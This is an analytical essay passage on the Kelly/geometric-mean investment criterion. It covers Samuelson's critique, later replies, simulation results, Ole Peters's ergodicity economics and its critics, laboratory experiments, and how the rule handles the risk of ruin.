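A beats B in two events out of three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. An investor who compares them in pairs has no best choice. Over many rounds this problem disappears for options with different geometric means, because the option with the higher G is then more likely to finish ahead, and a ranking by G cannot be circular. The objection is therefore serious over a few rounds, where Latané's theorem gives no guarantee anyway.

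### The replies to Samuelson

Markowitz, who defended the rule in 1976 and again in 2006, argued that Samuelson's result depends on what stays constant as the horizon grows. In the 2006 article, which Ziemba quotes, he granted that if utility depends on final wealth in the same way at every horizon, the rule's expected utility does not even approach the best available. But if utility depends on the growth rate achieved, the rule is asymptotically optimal. That growth rate converges to the logarithm of G, so the investor with the highest G gets the best growth rate whatever the exact shape of the utility function.

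This is a valid way to justify the rule, but it requires an unusual attitude to money. Ending with a tenth of the wealth one could have had lowers the logarithmic growth rate by 0.115 a period over 20 periods, but by only 0.0023 over 1,000. The investor must care less and less about losing nine tenths of the final sum as the horizon gets longer. A fund manager whose clients judge him by his annual growth rate might feel that way, but someone saving for retirement has no reason to.

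David Luenberger's 1993 defence of the rule has no final date. As Ziemba describes it, Luenberger's investor has preferences over infinite sequences of wealth, and two sequences that differ in only a finite number of periods count as equally good. If returns are independent and identically distributed, events that depend only on the infinite tail have a probability of 0 or 1, so rare disasters no longer matter. An investor with the simplest preferences of this kind should maximize expected log wealth. Under a second kind, the investor trades off the mean of log wealth against its variance. Even an infinitely patient investor might therefore not choose the highest G, and the theory is little help to anyone who will need the money by a certain date.

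Aurell, Baviera and colleagues (1999), in *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives*, object to the role of rare events in Samuelson's counterexamples. Over time, the outcomes that dominate expected utility become vanishingly unlikely. If Tom follows his own preferences, he will almost surely end up with less utility, by his own standard, than if he had copied Dick. His strategy looks better only when averaged over a huge number of Toms, a few of whom become extremely rich. Aurell and colleagues think economists have paid too little attention to whether such an average should guide one person. Ole Peters later built a theory on a similar distinction.

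This is the most interesting reply, but it does not refute Samuelson. He had already accepted that the rule almost surely produces more utility. Over any finite horizon the rare events can still happen, and for Harriet they are disasters rather than windfalls. Ignoring events because they are improbable would also rule out much sensible insurance.

The reply is stronger if utility has both a floor and a ceiling, since a rare disaster can then reduce expected utility only by a limited amount. Harriet's utility has a ceiling but no floor, because −1/w falls without limit as her wealth approaches zero. For investors whose utility has both, Samuelson found that the growth-optimal portfolio can be the best fixed portfolio, but that infinitely many nearby portfolios eventually reach the same level of utility. Even the best fixed portfolio is not optimal for these investors, who usually do better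 by taking more risk than the rule prescribes when they are poor and less when they are rich.

Ziemba accepts Samuelson's mathematical points but denies that they make the rule less useful. He says supporters of the Kelly criterion never claimed it was optimal for every utility function. He partly blames Samuelson's influence for the reluctance of finance academics and professionals to recommend it. He defends the rule on the practical ground that it works well for a long series of similar, favourable bets.

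### How long is the long run?

The number of bets the rule needs to be likely to win depends heavily on the risk. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* (1993) concludes that the long run "can be quite long" in risky situations, such as many business ventures and undiversified holdings of speculative shares. When risk is low, the rule can be almost certain to win after a moderate number of plays. In Samuelson's example, Dick needs nearly 200 periods for a 99 percent chance of being ahead of Harriet.

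Ziemba reports a simulation that he and Donald Hausch published in 1986. A gambler with 1,000 makes 700 bets, each at one of five odds from 1–1 to 5–1. Every bet returns an average of 1.14 per unit staked, and the chance of winning ranges from 57 percent at the shortest odds to 19 percent at the longest. Ziemba and Hausch ran the simulation 1,000 times with full Kelly stakes and with half Kelly stakes.

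| Result | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
| Median | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Mean | 48,135 | 13,069 |
| Highest | 483,883 | 111,770 |
| Runs ending above 500 | 916 | 990 |
| Runs ending above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs ending above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Full Kelly made far more money than half Kelly in a typical run, but after 700 favourable bets it left the gambler with no profit in 13 percent of runs, compared with 4.6 percent for half Kelly. Its worst run lost more than 98 percent of the starting money. A later, larger set of simulations of the same game produced even lower minimums, 4 for full Kelly and 111 for half Kelly.

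The low growth rate makes these losses less surprising. The 14 percent edge applies only to the stake, which ranges from 14 percent of wealth at odds of 1–1 to 2.8 percent at 5–1, so a full Kelly gambler's wealth typically grows by only about 0.4 percent per bet. After all 700 bets, the full Kelly gambler has only about a 0.72 probability, by a normal approximation, of being ahead of a half Kelly gambler who faced the same results.

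How much this matters depends on how quickly the bets come. Ziemba's leading example of a suitable user is the Medallion hedge fund, which made thousands of trades lasting between three and eight seconds. He says he taught its founder, Jim Simons, about Kelly betting in 1992. The fund's exceptional profits are weak evidence for the rule, because they depended first on finding so many favourable trades. But a fund like that can make 700 bets very quickly, while someone who chooses a portfolio once a year will make perhaps 40 such choices before retiring.

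## Do time averages or the danger of ruin justify the rule?

The physicist Ole Peters recommends the same choices as Latané for wealth that compounds, but for a different reason. An expected value averages over everything that could happen, while a person lives through only one sequence of events. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, argues that economists have confused this average with what one person experiences over time. He thinks a decision maker should maximize the time average, the growth rate one person experiences over a very long run.

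### The coin that pays 1.5 or 0.6

Peters's standard example is a fair coin that multiplies a player's whole wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. A is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 percent a toss. G is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949, so someone who keeps playing loses about 5 percent a toss in the long run. After 100 tosses, a starting dollar has an expected value of about $131.50 and a median value of about half a cent. About 14 percent of players end with more than they started with.

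Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its average over all possible outcomes. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, but the change in its logarithm is. Over a long run, that change averages ln G per toss, which is also its expected value on a single toss. Maximizing the time-average growth rate of compounding wealth therefore means choosing the option with the highest G. This argument relies on the law of large numbers, as Latané's did. Peters credits Kelly and some earlier writers with connecting the geometric mean to gambling, but does not mention Latané.

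Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, accepts that an expected value is meaningful when many people agree to share their results. In the coin game, if two people each toss their own coin and split their total wealth equally after every round, G rises to 0.998. With three people it is 1.016, so all three get richer in the long run from a game that would make each of them poorer alone. As the group grows, G approaches 1.05.

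The paradox in that paper's title concerns a lottery that pays $1 if a coin's first heads comes on the first toss, $2 if it comes on the second, $4 if it comes on the third, and so on. The expected payout is infinite, yet people would rarely pay more than $10 for a ticket. Bernoulli explained this with logarithmic utility. Peters asked how wealth would grow if the same percentage gains and losses kept recurring, and got essentially the same formula. By that formula, someone with $1,000 should pay at most about $5.97. The answer depends on his assumption that the gamble scales with wealth. If the prizes stayed fixed in dollars, the winnings would add up instead of compounding, and the average payout per ticket would grow without limit.

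### When gains add instead of compounding

Peters's main addition to Latané is a general way to find the quantity to maximize. He looks for a function of wealth that, apart from random noise, changes at a constant rate. This function is the logarithm if wealth compounds, and wealth itself if wealth changes by fixed amounts.

Suppose the coin pays $50 on heads and costs $40 on tails, however much money the player has. The average gain is $5 a toss, whether averaged over outcomes or over time, and about 86 percent of players are ahead after 100 tosses. Someone who maximizes growth will accept this game, provided they can borrow when their money runs low.

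Other kinds of growth lead to other functions. If the square root of wealth changes by fixed amounts, for example, a growth maximizer makes the same choices as Tom, the investor with square-root utility in Samuelson's example. Peters suggests that people who seem to have different attitudes to risk may just be in different circumstances.

### Does this answer Samuelson?

Samuelson accepted that the option with the highest G almost certainly yields the most wealth in the long run, but he denied that someone who also cares about the unlikely outcomes must therefore choose it. Peters replies that weighing those outcomes means averaging over copies of oneself in parallel universes, an average that nobody experiences.

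Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, rightly reply that expected utility involves no such copies. It weighs outcomes by their probability before anyone knows which will happen, and nobody has to receive the average. Harriet, the cautious investor in Samuelson's example, can fear a run of bad periods without imagining copies of herself.

Peters also averages over outcomes. The growth rate over any finite number of rounds is uncertain, and he ranks gambles by its expected value. He averages growth rates because they converge in the long run, which is also the basis of Latané's theorem. His argument therefore assumes the premise Samuelson rejected, that the choice should depend on what almost certainly happens in the long run.

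Peters and Alexander Adamou add in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) that a gamble can raise a person's expected utility while almost surely reducing their utility in the long run. The coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 does this to someone whose utility is proportional to wealth. Aurell and colleagues had made the same point about Tom, and Samuelson had conceded it.

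Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which the growth rate is a poor guide. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. The first multiplies wealth by 0.001 every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 0.9999 and otherwise by 10^−200,000, so it has a 99.97 percent chance of leaving $10 million. G is 10^−3 for the first process and about 10^−19 for the second, so the rule favours the first, which is certain to leave the person destitute. After about 7,000 rounds, the second process would probably have multiplied wealth by 10^−200,000 at least once, leaving the first ahead.

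Peters concedes in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) that time averages matter in practice only if there is enough time for the possibilities to play out. He also doubts that any decision is truly isolated, since people usually live on with the consequences. This is reasonable, but someone who lives on with the consequences is still better off starting with $10 million than with a thousandth of a cent.

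Matthew Ford and John Kay make a broader criticism in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023). They describe Peters's programme, ergodicity economics, as traditional growth maximization "with a new metaphysical justification", and argue that a general theory of risky choice cannot leave out psychology. Peters and ten colleagues responded in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023). They say Ford and Kay wrongly assume that the theory applies only when no measurable uncertainty remains. They also say experiments can distinguish it from expected utility theory.

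Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard portfolio problem. If stocks have an expected return of 7 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, and cash returns 2 percent, a growth maximizer puts (0.07 − 0.02)/0.20² = 125 percent of their wealth into stocks, borrowing the extra. An investor with power utility divides that share by η, a measure of risk aversion, so the theories agree only when η is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. Harriet's η is 2, so she would hold 62.5 percent of her wealth in stocks.

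Toda traces this reasoning to Latané's 1959 article and complains that Peters has added little to it. He also asks how much a person should spend and save in youth, middle age and retirement. Maximizing growth gives no sensible answer, because any spending reduces growth. This is a serious gap, but Toda's charge of "pseudoscience" is too strong, because he accepts that the portfolio formula is testable, and Peters's theory also predicts that the same person will be more cautious when gains compound than when they add.

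### An experiment in Copenhagen

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested that prediction on 18 people. On each of two days, the participants started with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and first learned how nine images affected their balance by watching it change. Each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner on one day, and multiplied the balance by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two, on the other.

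Participants then made 312 choices a day between two gambles, each with an even chance of producing either of two images, without seeing the results. At the end of each day, the researchers applied ten randomly chosen outcomes to the balance and paid it out, up to 2,000 kroner.

Growth maximization predicts an η of 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were about 0.15 and 1.15. Every participant was more cautious on the multiplicative day, and the average increase in η was 1.00.

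A simpler measure supports only part of the prediction. On each day, linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles in 25 of the choices. Participants chose the logarithmic option 72 percent of the time on the multiplicative day, as the theory predicts. On the additive day they chose it 49 percent of the time, although a perfect growth maximizer would never have chosen it. The evidence that people adjust to compounding is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ignore risk when gains add.

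Doctor and colleagues, responding to an early version of the study, offered another explanation for the shift, which is that multiplicative gambles are harder to assess and people tend to avoid gambles whose odds they cannot work out. They also objected that the researchers analysed each choice separately, although participants received only the final balance. Meder and colleagues make no claims about how people handle real wealth outside the laboratory.

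*Are risk preferences optimal?* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2023) reported strong support from a pilot with 11 people and proposed a larger, preregistered experiment with up to 150. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, July 2026) reported a preregistered experiment in which participants' wealth changed after every trial, and again found strong evidence for the predicted shift. Peters co-authored the 2026 study, and Oliver Hulme worked on both it and the 2021 one, so an independent replication would still be valuable.

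Even a perfect replication could not show that the rule is rational. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) points out that a growth maximizer can be described as an expected utility maximizer with a matching utility function. Choices in a single setting therefore cannot distinguish the two. A change in behaviour between settings is evidence against a fixed utility function, but it doesn't show which behaviour is better. In the Copenhagen experiment, someone who wanted the highest expected payout should have used linear utility on both days, apart from the effect of the payout limit. Whether the participants were wise to be more cautious depends on what they wanted from the money.

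### A return of zero

The danger of ruin might justify the rule in a different way. Any option that could wipe out all wealth has a G of zero, so the rule ranks it below every option with a positive G, however small the risk and however large the prize. It would reject a gamble that almost always multiplies wealth by 1,000 but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, makes a similar case for avoiding ruin in *Skin in the Game* (2018) and credits Kelly and Peters with the underlying idea. One of his examples is Russian roulette for a million dollars. The expected prize is about $833,000 a round, but anyone who keeps playing will die. The economist Robin Hanson has applied Kelly's reasoning to bets that risk civilization.

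Eli Dourado considers a related policy in Cato Unbound's *What Happens When We Risk Civilization Itself* (2019), under which society would use minimax for gambles that could annihilate civilization and maximize expected value for everything else. Latané rejected minimax because it ignores all favourable outcomes, but his own criterion also ignores them when a return of zero is possible.

With money, the practical lesson is usually to bet less. Red in Latané's coin game returns 2.50 or 0, so it has a G of zero for someone who stakes everything. If the same person stakes a sixth of their wealth and keeps the rest in cash, G is 1.02. But nobody can stake a sixth of their life, and some risks to civilization are equally indivisible, so people who follow the rule can only refuse such risks.

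That advice doesn't help if every option carries some risk of ruin. Suppose one option has a 1 percent chance of ruin each year and another has a 0.1 percent chance. Over fifty years, the chance of survival is about 61 percent with the first and 95 percent with the second, but both have a G of zero. If death counts as ruin, this is the normal situation, because every way of living carries some chance of dying.

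Latané's maximum chance subgoal can rank these two options over fifty years, but it may rank the more dangerous one higher. If the riskier option pays slightly more in every year that its holder survives, it has about a 61 percent chance of finishing ahead. One could instead rank options by their chance of survival and use the geometric mean only to break ties, but then even a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk of ruin would justify giving up any amount of growth.

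### Losses short of zero

The rule's extreme caution disappears if the worst outcome leaves even a little money. Suppose the one-in-a-million disaster leaves a millionaire with one dollar instead of nothing. The gamble's G rises from zero to almost 1,000, and the rule strongly favours it, though most people would see little difference between the two disasters.

Severe losses are also common under the rule. *A Rational Risk Policy?* (Geboers and Depaire, 2023) cites Thorp's calculation that a full Kelly investor has a 50 percent chance of losing half their wealth at some point. The chance is 12.5 percent for a half Kelly investor. These figures assume normally distributed returns and reinvestment of all profits.

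Even cautious stakes can lead to noticeable losses. Geboers and Depaire simulated a trader who has an even chance of gaining 1.25 times the amount at risk or losing all of it. The stake that maximizes growth is 10 percent of wealth. When the trader risked only 1 percent on each of 250 trades, the largest fall in wealth from a previous peak averaged 12 percent across all runs and 21 percent in the worst tenth.

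Someone who cannot recover from a large loss may be ruined well before their wealth reaches zero. A retired person with $100,000 who needs $60,000 for living costs could apply the rule only to the other $40,000. On an even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, the Kelly stake would then be $8,000 instead of $20,000. But the rule does not provide a way to set the $60,000 limit.

The case for avoiding ruin is strongest when the danger recurs. Someone who faces a 1 percent chance of ruin in each round has a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred rounds. This figure comes from multiplying the chances of surviving each round and doesn't depend on the geometric mean.

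Latané's proof gives no reason to refuse a one-time gamble just because it has some chance of a zero return. Anyone who refuses it based on G alone has to assume, as logarithmic utility does, that having nothing is infinitely bad. This is hard to believe about money, since a bankrupt person can still earn a living. It is more plausible for human extinction, but then the argument depends on how much survival is worth, which a theorem about compounding wealth cannot establish.
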